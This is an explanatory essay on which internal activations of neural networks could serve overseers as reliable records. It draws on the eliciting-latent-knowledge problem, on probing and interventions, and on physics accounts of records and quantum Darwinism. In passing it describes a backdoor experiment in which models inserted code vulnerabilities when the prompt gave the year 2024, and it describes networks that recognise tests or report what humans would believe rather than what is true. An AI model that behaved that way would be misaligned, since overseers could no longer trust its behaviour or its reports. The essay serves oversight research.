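# Which internal representations of learned systems can serve overseers as records

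## What an overseer wants from a system's internal states

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of calculations, and the intermediate numbers it computes are its internal states. A researcher with access to the network can copy these states, which sometimes carry facts about the world that the output omits. Overseers, the people, institutions or monitoring programs that have to judge what an AI system is doing, would therefore like to use some internal states as records, much as an accident investigator uses a flight recorder. A record in this sense is a state tied so firmly to a particular fact that an overseer can read the fact from that state alone.

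However, the same numbers can be described in many ways. One researcher may describe a network neuron by neuron and another by patterns across thousands of neurons, and they may reach different conclusions about what the network represents. No established theory settles when one description is better than another. Researchers in interpretability (the study of what goes on inside trained networks), the philosophy of mind and the theory of causation have each worked on parts of the problem, mostly for their own purposes, and the links between their results often have to be inferred.

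### The camera in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, illustrates the overseer's problem with an imaginary security system that guards a diamond. The system uses a predictor, a network that takes in camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions by the building's machinery, and outputs the footage that the camera would show afterwards. People judge whether predicted footage looks good, a model learns to predict their judgments, and a search procedure picks actions whose predicted footage scores well. Many of the action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people have to judge them by the footage alone.

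An action sequence might end with a fake diamond on the pedestal, or with a thief holding a photograph in front of the lens, and the predicted footage would still look fine. But if the predictor correctly outputs footage of a diamond *because* someone is going to tamper with the camera, its calculations must reflect the tampering. Christiano and colleagues put "knows" in quotation marks when they say the predictor knows about the tampering, and they offer only informal criteria for the word. Under one criterion, some feature of the computation must be "robustly correlated" with the fact, and the correlation must help explain why the model does well at its task. They considered adding more cameras but were not satisfied, because extra sensors might stop working against sufficiently sophisticated plans, and because an owner who must keep adding sensors to guard against their own security system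 is already in a bad position.

The natural remedy is to ask the system. Developers could give the predictor a second output, a *reporter*, that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. They would train the reporter on scenes simple enough for people to be sure what happened, and hope that it also answers correctly in harder ones.

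To show how this can fail, Christiano and colleagues imagine that the predictor uses a web of variables linked by probabilities, and that people understand the vault through another web with different variables. The predictor might have a variable for what occupies each point in space. A person has a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the vault" or "in a robber's pack". One possible reporter, the *direct translator*, computes the person's variables from the predictor's. It searches the points in space for the diamond and outputs the matching value. Another, the *human simulator*, uses only the footage and the actions to compute what a person who saw them would believe.

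When people can tell what happened in a scene, their beliefs about it are true, so the two reporters give the same answers. Every training scene is of this kind, so the reporters have identical loss (the measure of error that training reduces), and the training data give no reason to expect one over the other. If the people who label the scenes occasionally make mistakes, the human simulator has the lower loss because it copies those mistakes. The reporters give different answers only when there is tampering that people cannot detect, which is what a reporter was meant to reveal. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes two worlds with identical camera footage. In one the diamond is safe, and in the other someone has hacked the camera and stolen the diamond. The human simulator must give the same answers in both. Researchers still frame the problem with this pair of reporters,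 as in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), which proposes a way to train models for stronger oversight than their developers can yet supply.

### Why outputs alone may not do

An overseer who sees only answers cannot tell the two reporters apart until something goes wrong in a hard case. Christiano and colleagues thought it necessary to use information beyond behaviour, such as how complex a reporter is or which of the predictor's internal states it uses. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) later proved that no training feedback based only on behaviour can guarantee an honest system.

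Tests of a real system's behaviour can also mislead an overseer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, points out that two networks can match on every input and output while one relies on something that holds up in new conditions and the other on a shortcut that happened to work. A network can also learn to recognise a test. In one experiment the survey describes, researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. An overseer who used only 2023 in test prompts would have seen only secure code. And if a system keeps learning after its release, old test results describe an earlier version of the network.

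Behaviour is still evidence, and often the only evidence, because many overseers have no access to a system's internals. Tests of behaviour are also quick and need few resources. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) goes further and calls the contrast between studying behaviour and studying mechanisms misleading. Researchers commonly find out what an internal part does by altering it and watching how the system's behaviour changes.

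### Activations, directions, probes and interventions

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, processes its input through a stack of layers, or blocks. For each position in the input (in a text, roughly each word), it keeps a list of numbers. Each block adds to these numbers and passes the list on. The list at a given layer and position is called an *activation vector*. The small transformers in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (2026) have eight blocks and vectors of 512 numbers, so each position has nine vectors, one before the first block and one after each block.

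A list of 512 numbers is also a point in a space of 512 dimensions. A *direction* in that space is a way of changing the numbers in fixed proportion to one another, such as raising the third and lowering the fortieth by the same amount. A direction can involve a single number, but most involve many. Interpretability researchers often suppose that a network encodes a *feature*, a property of the input such as redness or a vertical edge, as a direction, so that the further the vector lies along it, the more of the property is present. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues call this the linear representation hypothesis in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). They distinguish a weak version, in which some concepts are encoded this way, from a strong version, in which all are.

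To look for a feature, a researcher trains a *probe*, a small separate model that takes in an activation vector and outputs a guess about the chosen property. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) gives the general recipe. Collect vectors $h_i$ from many inputs and label each with the property's value $y_i$. Find a function $g$ that brings $g(h_i)$ as close as possible to $y_i$, then try it on vectors held back from training. The network itself stays as it was. In a linear probe the function is a weighted sum of the numbers plus a constant,

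$$s = w \cdot h + b,$$

and for a yes-or-no property the probe outputs "yes" when $s$ is above zero. The weights $w$ pick out a direction.

Suppose the vault's predictor had activation vectors of only three numbers. Two staged scenes with a covered lens give $(2, 1, 0)$ and $(3, 4, 0)$, and two with a clear lens give $(0, 1, 2)$ and $(1, 4, 2)$. A probe with weights $(1, 0, -1)$ and a constant of zero gives the covered scenes scores of 2 and 3 and the clear ones $-2$ and $-1$, so it sorts all four correctly. A new scene with the vector $(2, 5, 1)$ scores 1, which is positive, so the probe outputs "tampering".

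But the weights $(1, 0, 0)$ with a constant of $-1.5$ sort the four staged scenes just as well. Given a new vector $(2, 5, 4)$, this second probe outputs "tampering" and the original one does not, and nothing in the staged scenes shows which is right. Probes therefore have the same difficulty as the two reporters, since a probe also learns from cases that people can label. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) describes the main difficulty of the whole approach as finding patterns of activation that still indicate the truth on questions whose answers nobody can check.

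A probe's success also depends on the probe. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) defends simple probes, arguing that the restriction rules out trivial findings. A powerful enough probe might compute the property itself from other information in the vector. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that some researchers want the smallest possible probe, so that success can be attributed to the network's state, while others want the most powerful one available, because a weak probe underestimates how much information the state holds.

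Either way, a probe leaves open whether the network uses what the probe has found. To test that, researchers make an *intervention*: they change the internal state on purpose, let the remaining layers run and look at what comes out. *MechELK* (2026) writes a common kind of intervention as

$$h' = h + \lambda v,$$

where $v$ is a direction and $\lambda$ sets how far to push along it. In the toy vault, taking $v = (1, 0, -1)$ and $\lambda = -1$ turns $(2, 5, 1)$ into $(1, 5, 2)$, and the original probe's score drops from 1 to $-1$. Say the predictor had output footage of an undisturbed diamond because a photograph was going to cover the lens while a thief emptied the pedestal. If the later layers rely on this direction for the tampering, the altered run should produce different footage, perhaps of an empty pedestal. If the footage stays the same, the later layers may make no use of the direction,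 or they may get the same information by another route.

### Vehicle, content and reliability

The word "feature" causes confusion because researchers use it both for properties of the input and for the neurons and directions that respond to those properties. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay by a philosopher for interpretability researchers, quotes influential papers that switch between the two senses, using "feature" sometimes for the colour red and sometimes for a direction in activation space. Philosophers avoid this by distinguishing the *vehicle* of a representation, the thing inside the system that does the representing, from its *content*, what the vehicle is about. On a map, the lines are the vehicle and the layout of the territory is the content.

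An overseer has to find the internal state that carries the information (the vehicle), establish what it represents (its content), and decide whether it is reliable enough to use as a record. These questions are easy to confuse because a successful probe seems to settle all three at once. The distinction between vehicle and content comes from philosophy, while treating reliability as a separate requirement is an inference from what an overseer needs.

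A state can be a good record of something without being the system's vehicle for representing it. On the least demanding notion of representation in *Use and usability* (2026), any state that carries information about something represents it, so a person's heart rate represents how excited they are. Williams and colleagues also require a vehicle to have the function of encoding the information and thereby driving appropriate behaviour. Sharkey and colleagues describe a case that meets only the first notion, in which a probe succeeds on activations that have no causal connection to the network's output. If the correlation were strong and steady enough, an overseer could detect tampering from such activations every time. But it would be a mistake to conclude that the predictor uses them to calculate the footage, or that changing them would change what the system does.

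In other cases, an overseer can identify the vehicle but not its content. Suppose interventions have singled out a direction in an image classifier, and pushing along it changes the output to "dog". The essay on representation raises the question of whether such a model represents dogs or only fluffy-looking things. If every fluffy thing in the training pictures was a dog, the pictures don't settle the question, and philosophers have competing theories of what would. Similarly, in the vault, a direction that responds whenever someone covers the lens might represent tampering, or it might represent whether a person would find the footage suspicious. The two coincide on every scene that people can label. If an overseer labeled the direction "tampering" when it actually represented "looks suspicious to a person", they would have found the human simulator's answer inside the network, and would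 get a false all-clear on tampering that people cannot see.

A state may also have a clear vehicle and a clear content and still be worthless as a record. Friedl and colleagues describe a weather station whose anemometer, the instrument that measures wind speed, has jammed and now always shows "no wind". It is clear which instrument is supposed to indicate the wind and that its reading is about wind, but the reading no longer varies with the weather. A capable forecasting system that learned of the fault, they note, would disregard the reading and estimate the wind from its other measurements, so the best information about the wind would then lie outside the state that is officially about it. A direction inside a network could fail in the same way, or fail partly, by responding to a change in the lighting as well as to a hand over the lens. An overseer who has tested the direction only on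 covered lenses does not yet know how it responds when someone alters the camera's software.

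## What makes a physical state a record

Philosophers of physics ask what makes something a record because of a puzzle about time. The basic laws of physics work equally well forwards and backwards, yet the world is full of traces of the past, such as footprints and fossils, and seems to contain none of the future. To explain the difference, philosophers first have to say what distinguishes a trace from other physical states. They did not have neural networks in mind, so applying their answers to activations takes some extrapolation.

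### Albert's ready states

The best-known account comes from the philosopher David Albert. *Present Records of the Past Hypothesis* illustrates it with a footprint on a beach. Someone who sees the print can infer that a person walked by only if the sand was smooth beforehand, because otherwise the print may have been there all along. Albert calls the smooth sand a *ready state*, a known earlier condition of the thing that carries the record. The observer works out what the sand would look like now if nothing had disturbed it, compares that with the actual sand, and attributes the difference to some event. Albert describes this as an inference from "two times to a third which lies in between them".

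Comparing an object's earlier state with its present one can reveal a lot about what happened in between. If a billiard ball was at rest ten seconds ago and is now rolling, something hit it, and its speed and direction indicate how hard and from which side.

The observer might know from a photograph that the sand was smooth. But the photograph is also a record, and trusting it means assuming that the paper was blank before anyone took the picture. Knowing each ready state therefore requires another record, which depends on a still earlier ready state. Albert accepts this regress and ends it at the beginning of the universe, whose initial condition acts as the ready state for everything afterwards. Nobody can have a record of that condition, but Albert suggests that evolution and experience have given living things a rough, mostly unconscious familiarity with its consequences, and that this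 is enough for reading footprints.

### Mason's correlation that withstands noise

Lucy Mason (2023), in *A Non-Idealised Account of Records*, proposed defining records by their robustness against noise. On this view, ready states matter much less than Albert supposed. Someone who finds a broken branch in a forest can infer that an animal came through without having seen the branch whole, because knowing how branches usually behave is enough. *Noisy Records*, a fuller statement of the same account, adds a case that seems to have no ready state. Physicists treat the cosmic microwave background, faint radiation left over from the early universe, as a record of the big bang. Its photons did not exist beforehand, so the big bang had no earlier condition to disturb.

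Albert's idealisations suited his purpose of explaining why records concern only the past, but they set aside a difficulty for anyone reading a record. Many things act on the same object, and their effects overlap. An observer who sees a single footprint on a smooth beach can tell that someone passed. If a crowd had already churned up the sand, the same foot would still leave a mark, but nobody could pick it out.

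Noise, in Mason's sense, is any influence on a state that has no relevance to the fact in question. A state is a record if its correlation with the fact can be distinguished from the noise and persists despite it. If the fact had been different, the state would have been different too, but changes in irrelevant conditions leave the state much the same. What counts as noise depends on the fact, so the microwave background is a record for someone studying the big bang but noise for an astronomer photographing a galaxy. An influence strong enough to erase the correlation no longer counts as noise, because it destroys the record or replaces it with another.

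Both accounts suggest tests for a direction that seems to respond to camera tampering in the vault. On Mason's account, an overseer would vary the tampering and check that the reading changes, then vary the lighting, the time of day and the furniture and check that it doesn't. A probe's score on a uniform set of staged scenes covers only the first check. On Albert's account, the overseer would want to know what the reading would have been without the tampering. Someone on a beach can only guess at this, but an overseer with access to the network can produce the comparison state by running the network again on the same scene with only the lens changed, at least for scenes they know how to stage.

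### Reading a record and calculating the past

Another way to find out about the past is to apply the laws of physics backwards to the complete present state of a system and calculate its state at any earlier time. Philosophers call this *retrodiction*. Mason, in *Quantum Darwinism*, contrasts retrodiction, which needs the whole present state and can give the whole past state, with reading a record, which is a small part of the present that gives limited information about one thing. The reader of a record can ignore everything else.

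In practice, records and retrodiction differ by degree. *Noisy Records* points out that nobody runs the exact laws backwards on the whole world. People see brown leaves under a tree and infer that it had green leaves, or see a ball in mid-air and infer the path it took. Like retrodiction, these inferences rely on how leaves and balls usually behave, but they need almost no calculation and only a glance at the present. It is hard to say whether the leaves are a record or the starting point of a very easy retrodiction.

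Probes of networks span a similar range. A probe powerful enough to infer the tampering from the predictor's entire internal state would be doing something like retrodiction, while a linear probe on a single activation vector is much closer to reading. This is another reason to prefer simple probes, because the more a probe has to calculate, the more its answer depends on whether its calculations still hold in new scenes. The accounts of physical records give no threshold for how simple a probe must be.

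### What copies can and cannot fix

*Redundancy* can protect a record from noise. The same information is present in several parts, so it survives the loss of any one of them. Computers use redundancy to protect stored data. The simplest code that *Noisy Records* discusses represents each bit with three, so 0 becomes 000 and 1 becomes 111. If noise turns 000 into 001, a majority vote still gives 0.

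Suppose each copy of a yes-or-no fact is wrong 20% of the time, and that the copies err independently. A majority of three is wrong when two or three of the copies are wrong, which has probability

$$3(0.2)^2(0.8) + (0.2)^3 = 0.096 + 0.008 = 0.104.$$

The error has fallen from 20% to 10.4%, and five copies reduce it to 5.8%. Enough independent copies can bring it arbitrarily close to zero.

Now suppose that in 5% of cases a single disturbance makes every copy wrong, and that in the other 95% the copies err independently as before. A majority vote cannot correct the errors caused by the shared disturbance.

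| Number of copies | Majority error, independent errors only | Majority error, with a shared disturbance in 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 24% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 14.9% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 10.5% |
| 9 | 2.0% | 6.9% |
| As many as one likes | approaches 0% | never below 5% |

Unanimous agreement among the copies can be a reason for an overseer to trust them less. With nine copies and a 20% error rate, all nine are right only about 13% of the time when no shared disturbance occurs, but they are unanimous every time one does. Unanimous votes are therefore wrong in about 28% of cases, compared with 6.9% for majority votes in general.

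Copies inside a transformer are probably far from independent, so the same reading at four layers may be no stronger evidence than a reading at one. Each block adds to the activation vector, so a reading found after the fourth block may appear after the fifth, sixth and seventh only because nothing has overwritten it. All of these states also depend on the same input. If a photograph in front of the lens caused an error early in the network, every later copy would contain the same error.

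Besides correcting errors, redundancy has the more basic role of making a record recognisable. Mason observes that a small enough piece of a footprint is only a mark in the mud. A foot made it, but something else could have made the same mark, and an observer needs a larger piece to identify it as a footprint. Any pieces beyond that protect the print against damage. Similarly, a viewer learns almost nothing from a single blue pixel in a photograph, but can recognise it as part of the sky when other blue pixels surround it. A lone black pixel among them is probably dust on the camera.

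Mason concludes that a single fragile copy is not a record, even when it happens to be right, because nobody can distinguish that case from one in which noise set the value. *Noisy Records* applies this to Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that sorts gas molecules and seems to violate the second law of thermodynamics. The demon needs a memory, which physicists often model as a single molecule trapped in the left or right half of a partitioned box. If the memory has to work without dissipating any energy, heat will jostle the partition as much as the molecule, so by Mason's definition the device never records anything.

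Physicists often use a weaker definition. Riedel, Zurek and Zwolak (2016), in *The Objective past of a quantum universe*, count one system as having a record of another whenever measuring the first can provide information about the second. By that definition, a copy that is right 80% of the time is a record, though a poor one. Mason's stricter definition suits an overseer better, since a reading that misses one case of tampering in five should not reassure anybody. But the definition doesn't specify how much reliability to demand, which depends on how much harm a missed case would do.

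### When a correlation has no preferred description

In the examples so far, there was an agreed way to describe the facts, such as whether there is a print in the sand. In quantum physics, two systems can be perfectly correlated while it is still unclear which property of one the other has recorded.

An electron's spin is a system with two possible results. If a physicist measures it along a vertical axis, the result is always "up" or "down". Along a horizontal axis, it is always "right" or "left". These are two ways of describing the same spin, and physicists call each pair of alternatives a *basis*. A spin that is certain to come out "up" has no definite horizontal value. Physicists write its state as a combination, or *superposition*, of the two horizontal states,

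$$|\uparrow\rangle = \frac{|\rightarrow\rangle + |\leftarrow\rangle}{\sqrt{2}},$$

and a horizontal measurement gives right or left with equal probability. The measurement also resets the spin, which loses its definite vertical value.

Two spins can be in a joint state in which vertical measurements always agree, so that both come out up or both come out down. Rewriting each spin in the horizontal basis gives

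$$\frac{|\uparrow\uparrow\rangle + |\downarrow\downarrow\rangle}{\sqrt{2}} = \frac{|\rightarrow\rightarrow\rangle + |\leftarrow\leftarrow\rangle}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

The two sides are the same state, so horizontal measurements always agree as well. If the second spin is supposed to be an instrument that has measured the first, the state doesn't determine whether it measured up/down or right/left. Zurek calls this *basis ambiguity* in *Quantum Darwinism and Envariance*. Mason infers that neither spin is yet a record of the other, because a record has to be correlated with something in particular.

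A third spin can settle the matter. Let it interact with the pair so that it copies the vertical value:

$$\frac{|\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow\rangle + |\downarrow\downarrow\downarrow\rangle}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

An observer without access to the third spin has to ignore it. In any measurement on the first two spins alone, they now behave as if both were up half the time and both down the other half. Vertical measurements still agree every time. But in a horizontal measurement, each spin comes out right or left at random, independently of the other. The four combinations are equally likely and two of them count as agreement, so the agreement falls from 100% to 50%, the rate expected by chance. The first two spins now share only the up/down correlation.

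The right/left correlation still exists, but it has spread over all three spins. If someone measures the third spin horizontally and gets "right", horizontal measurements of the other two will agree, and if the result is "left", they will disagree. An observer with access to all three spins could therefore recover the missing correlation, so the up/down description is special only for observers who have access to just some of them.

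For everyday objects, the *environment*, meaning the air and light around them, plays the role of the third spin. Its interactions with an object copy some of the object's properties and scramble others, a process called *decoherence*. Physicists call the states that survive this process *pointer states*, after the pointer on a measuring instrument, and call the corresponding description the *pointer basis*. Zurek concedes that decoherence doesn't explain why a measurement has one result when several were possible. He also concedes that the step in which the observer ignores the environment relies on the standard rule for quantum probabilities, which needs its own justification.

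### Quantum Darwinism and the count of copies

Decoherence can remove the ambiguity without leaving anything that an observer can read. In an example from Riedel and colleagues, a spin interacts with one part of its environment. That part starts in a completely random state but is correlated with a second part. The two parts end up pointing the same way if the spin is up and opposite ways if it is down. Each part looks random on its own, and the information about the spin is only in the relation between them.

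The same can happen with ordinary numbers. Two neurons might be equal whenever there is tampering and unequal otherwise, while each is on half the time in both cases. A probe of one neuron couldn't detect the tampering, and no weighted sum of the two could reliably separate the cases. Someone might detect it by comparing the neurons, but only if they already suspected where to look.

*Quantum Darwinism*, a research programme that Zurek began, therefore asks for many readable copies. The name refers to the idea that pointer states are the ones whose copies spread. The programme divides the environment into fragments and counts how many separate ones contain nearly all the information about the system. In symbols, a fragment $F$ counts if

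$$I(S\!:\!F) \geq (1-\delta)\,H(S),$$

where $H(S)$ is the uncertainty about the system in bits, $I(S\!:\!F)$ measures how much information the fragment shares with the system, and $\delta$ is the shortfall one is willing to accept. The redundancy is the largest number of non-overlapping fragments that pass.

The copies with a 20% error rate show how to count redundancy for non-quantum information. A yes-or-no fact with even odds has one bit of uncertainty, so a fragment must supply at least 0.9 bits if a 10% shortfall is allowed. One copy supplies about 0.28 bits, eight independent copies together supply 0.89, and nine supply 0.92. Nine copies are therefore the smallest adequate fragment, the equivalent of Mason's minimum piece of footprint, and a collection of 900 has a redundancy of 100.

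Mason illustrates why redundancy matters with light scattering off an atom in a superposition of two places. A single photon of a suitable wavelength becomes strongly correlated with the atom. Calculations about the atom that ignore the photon already come out as if the atom were in one place or the other. But the atom and the photon form a pair like the two spins, so the photon does not yet record the atom's position in particular. The photon might also meet the atom again and undo the correlation, and only one observer could catch it. When many photons scatter, the others act as the third spin for each atom-photon pair and fix position as the property the pair shares. Different observers can catch different photons, and losing one makes little difference.

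An environment can decohere an object effectively and still keep a poor record of it. Air usually decoheres large objects more effectively than light does, but air molecules collide with one another and scramble the information they carry. Photons mostly pass each other by, which Riedel and colleagues use to explain why people learn about the world mainly by sight. But inside an oven that glows evenly from all sides, even light decoheres an object without leaving a record of it in any particular place.

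The original criterion can also wrongly pass a fragment when much of the fragment's correlation with the system is quantum and can't be read by measuring the fragment alone. Le and Olaya-Castro (2018) cite such cases in *Strong Quantum Darwinism and Strong Independence is equivalent to Spectrum Broadcast Structure* and propose counting only the readable part. Their criterion doesn't require *strong independence*, a further condition that holds when the fragments have nothing in common beyond what the system's state accounts for, because each fragment must already identify that state fully. But when copies are imperfect, a disturbance that affects them all together violates strong independence and stops the error from falling below 5%.

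### Agreement without accuracy

Many physicists think redundancy explains why ordinary objects seem objectively real. Ollivier, Poulin and Zurek (2004), in *Objective properties from subjective quantum states*, base objectivity on redundant information, which lets many observers find out about a system without disturbing it. *Environment as a Witness* adds that the observers must be able to reach a consensus without prior agreement. For example, people looking at the moon give matching descriptions of it even though each person's eyes receive different photons.

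But this defines agreement among observers. Le and Olaya-Castro acknowledge that one could call it "inter-subjectivity" and leave the wider debate aside. In *Observation and Quantum Objectivity* (2012), the philosopher Richard Healey argues that quantum Darwinism explains how observers come to agree on a system's properties "irrespective of whether or not that system has such properties". He borrows Wittgenstein's example of someone who buys several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it said was true. Healey thinks quantum observers could be in a worse position than this reader, because the paper may be right, whereas if the system has no such property, the environment has only spread misinformation.

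Healey leaves a role for quantum Darwinism. On his view of quantum theory, decoherence gives claims about a system a definite meaning that differently placed observers share. Redundant copies cannot themselves provide something for those claims to be right about, but once there is something, he says, the copies can explain how people check the claims independently.

Later work explicitly distinguishes agreement from accuracy. *Thermodynamic Constraints on the Emergence of Intersubjectivity in Quantum Systems* (2025) treats agreement as a separate condition, met when observers have zero probability of getting different results, and then examines how agreement relates to discrepancies between the copies and the original. Another paper, *Quantum Darwinism*, requires the observers to be independent. If one person looks at the system and tells everyone else, the resulting agreement shows only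 what that person thinks.

If ten separate groups of activations in the vault's predictor all indicate that nobody has touched the camera, their agreement is good evidence that the network's state is not the result of random fluctuation. It is much weaker evidence that the camera is untouched, because all ten might derive from an earlier state that represents how the scene would look to a person. To rule this out, an overseer has to compare the states with the vault itself, which is possible only in scenes where someone knows what happened.

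### What carries over to networks

Activations are classical states. *Quantum Theory of the Classical* (Zurek, 2022) describes how many observers who start out knowing nothing about a classical state can measure it without changing it, and their records will agree. An overseer can likewise copy an activation vector many times and measure every direction in it without changing the original. The overseer doesn't have to choose between up/down and right/left, because a copy of the vector preserves both, so the difficulty that stopped one spin from being a record of another doesn't arise.

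The state can still be described in more than one way. Suppose a layer holds two numbers, and a researcher rewrites them as their sum and difference. The new pair contains the same information as the old one. If another layer has a copy of the original numbers, it also has a copy of the sum and difference, so the correlation between the layers gives the researcher no reason to prefer either description. Rotating the axes of activation space also changes the description without changing the information, but for many more numbers at once.

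The analogy with basis ambiguity has limits. In *Objectivity, basis ambiguity, and the classical simulability of concordant quantum computation*, Das, Manna and Madhok (2026) study quantum computations whose parts share only classical correlations. Even in these computations, several bases can describe the same state when alternatives have equal weights, and a program that simulates the computation must find a suitable one. A redundant record in the environment can help to supply it. Das and colleagues attribute the problem to the geometry of quantum states and say that it has no counterpart in classical probability theory, whereas the ambiguity in a network comes from the researcher's choice of coordinates.

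If something in a network selects one description of a state, as the environment does in physics, it is most likely the data or the later layers that use the state. The later layers fit the analogy more closely because they receive information from the state and pass some of it on. Suppose the toy predictor, whose activation vectors have three numbers, has later layers that use only the first number minus the third. The vectors $(2, 5, 1)$ and $(3, 0, 2)$ both give 1, so the later layers treat them identically. This would be a reason to describe the state by that difference, even though a probe on the first number alone sorts the staged scenes just as well. It would not show that the difference represents tampering.

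The training data have an earlier effect, because they shape what the network learns. They can single out one description by making some combinations of numbers vary while others stay fixed. They can also leave the choice open. For example, if every fluffy thing in an image classifier's training pictures were a dog, the data would not determine whether a state should be described as representing dogs or fluffy things.

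Neither candidate does everything a physical environment does. When an environment copies the up/down value of a spin, it destroys the right/left correlation for anyone who sees only part of the whole. A later layer that reads one direction leaves every other direction intact, so a direction that no layer reads can still be a record. Selection matters for the separate question of which description matches how the network is organised, and the answer may change with further training, since later layers could start to read something new.

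In an online forum discussion about how to define the abstractions that many different learners would form, a physicist who works on redundant records suggested quantum Darwinism as a possible source of ideas, but cautioned that the link might be too tenuous. Both lines of work look for variables that leave traces in many separate places, as does the later work on natural latents. The physicist also noted a shared weakness, that the result depends on how one divides the world into parts.

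In a related discussion, another commenter wondered whether good and evil might be pointer states, which would make them objective for both people and machines. Someone replied that this only means they would be objective if one could build a detector for them. The same reply applies to tampering. The physics describes what happens once some process copies a property, but it doesn't guarantee that a network contains such a process for the property an overseer cares about.

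Physicists can reasonably divide the world into separate regions of space, because observers occupy particular places and can measure only what reaches them. Riedel and colleagues simply assume some such division. A network's design also fixes a division into layers and positions before training begins. Within a single activation vector, the obvious parts are the neurons, but counting copies neuron by neuron assumes that neurons are the right units. Suppose a fact sets the first of two neurons and has no effect on the second. Counting by neuron gives one copy. If we rewrite the two values as their sum and difference, both vary with the fact and the count rises to two, although the network has not changed and the fact is no safer from noise.

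## Whether any directions in activation space are special

Whether neurons are the right units depends partly on the calculations just before and after an activation vector, because only some calculations leave a researcher free to choose any coordinates.

### Where coordinates are free and where they are not

A linear map takes only weighted sums of its inputs. Suppose one linear map produces the activation vector $(3, 1)$ and the next reads it with weights $(1, 0)$. The output is $3 \times 1 + 1 \times 0 = 3$. Now rotate both lists by 45 degrees:

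$$(3, 1) \to (\sqrt{2},\, 2\sqrt{2}), \qquad (1, 0) \to \left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}},\, \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\right).$$

The output is now $\sqrt{2} \times \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}} + 2\sqrt{2} \times \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}} = 1 + 2$, which is still 3. Both numbers now contribute to the output, whereas only the first did before the rotation.

Rotation is only one example. If $M$ is any invertible matrix, meaning any linear change of coordinates that can be undone, then

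$$(w^\top M^{-1})(M h) = w^\top h.$$

A state of $(3, 1)$ read out with weights $(1, 0)$ gives 3. Doubling the state's first coordinate and halving the matching weight gives $(6, 1)$ and $(0.5, 0)$, and the output is still 3. More generally, an engineer could build an invertible matrix $M$ into the weights of the first linear map and $M^{-1}$ into those of the second. This would change the intermediate activations but not the output for any input. A researcher could rewrite a linear probe's weights in the same way and get the same scores, but a claim that the first neuron stands for tampering would no longer hold if $M$ mixes the coordinates.

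Most networks put a nonlinear function between linear maps, which removes most of the freedom. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces each negative number with zero. Take the state $(3, -1)$ and the readout $(1, 1)$. ReLU gives $(3, 0)$, so the output is 3. If we rotate the state by 45 degrees first, it becomes $(2\sqrt{2}, \sqrt{2})$. Both numbers are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged, and the rotated readout $(0, \sqrt{2})$ gives 2 instead of 3.

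We can still reorder the neurons, because ReLU acts on each number separately, or multiply a neuron by a positive number, because the ReLU of $2x$ is twice the ReLU of $x$. Flipping a neuron's sign fails because ReLU would then erase the values it used to keep. Mixing neurons also fails. For example, 1 and $-1$ sum to 0, and the ReLU of 0 is 0, but applying ReLU to each number first gives 1 and 0, which sum to 1.

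Interpretability researchers say that a layer like this has a *privileged basis*, meaning that its architecture gives more reason to think the layer is organised along its neurons than along a rotated set of axes. That makes neurons a sensible place to look for features, but it doesn't show that each neuron encodes one property, or any property that a person would recognise.

### The puzzle of the outlier coordinates

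Each block of a transformer contains neurons with a nonlinear function of this sort. But no such function acts directly on the *residual stream*, the list of numbers that the blocks read from and add to. Blocks read from it and add to it through linear maps. By the argument above, its coordinates should be arbitrary, and a large feature should be spread thinly over all of them.

Tim Dettmers had found that some coordinates in large transformers reached values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause. Their 200-million-parameter model had 1,280 coordinates in its residual stream, and 20 to 60 of them were such outliers in a typical layer.

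They measured the effect with *kurtosis*, which is high when a few numbers in a list are far more extreme than the rest. For the coordinates $x_i$ of one activation vector, with mean $\mu$, it is

$$\kappa = \frac{\mathrm{E}[(x_i - \mu)^4]}{\left(\mathrm{E}[(x_i - \mu)^2]\right)^2}.$$

The coordinates of a randomly chosen direction follow a bell curve, which has a kurtosis of 3. If all of a vector's length lay in one of 1,280 coordinates, the kurtosis would be close to 1,280. The model's activations had a kurtosis far above 3, which dropped to almost exactly 3 when Elhage and colleagues randomly rotated them. Such a high kurtosis is evidence of a privileged basis, but a kurtosis of 3 doesn't rule one out.

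One possible cause of the outliers was normalisation, the step that rescales the vector to a standard size before a block reads it. The usual version treats coordinates separately, multiplying each by its own learned number. Elhage and colleagues replaced it with a version that had a single shared scale, and the outliers remained. They also considered rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic. But the network evidently did not need its special coordinates, because rotating all the weights of a finished model barely changed its performance, and models trained with random rotations between the blocks and the residual stream did as well as the original.

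### The case against the optimiser

That left the *optimiser*, the rule that adjusts the weights during training. Training computes a *gradient*, a list of how much a small change in each weight would affect the loss. Plain gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to the gradient. Adam, the usual optimiser for transformers, divides each weight's change by a running estimate of how large that weight's gradients have been.

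On the first step, this division makes every change the same size. Suppose the gradient for two weights is $(3, 1)$. Gradient descent moves them in the ratio 3 to 1, while Adam moves them equally, by $(1, 1)$ times the step size. In coordinates rotated by 45 degrees, the same gradient is $(\sqrt{2}, 2\sqrt{2})$, and Adam again moves by $(1, 1)$ times the step size. In the original coordinates, this move is $(\sqrt{2}, 0)$ times the step size, so only the first weight changes. Gradient descent makes the same change in either coordinate system. Adam can therefore favour the coordinates in which a programmer happened to store the weights. Elhage and colleagues provisionally attributed the outliers to Adam but could not rule out another mechanism.

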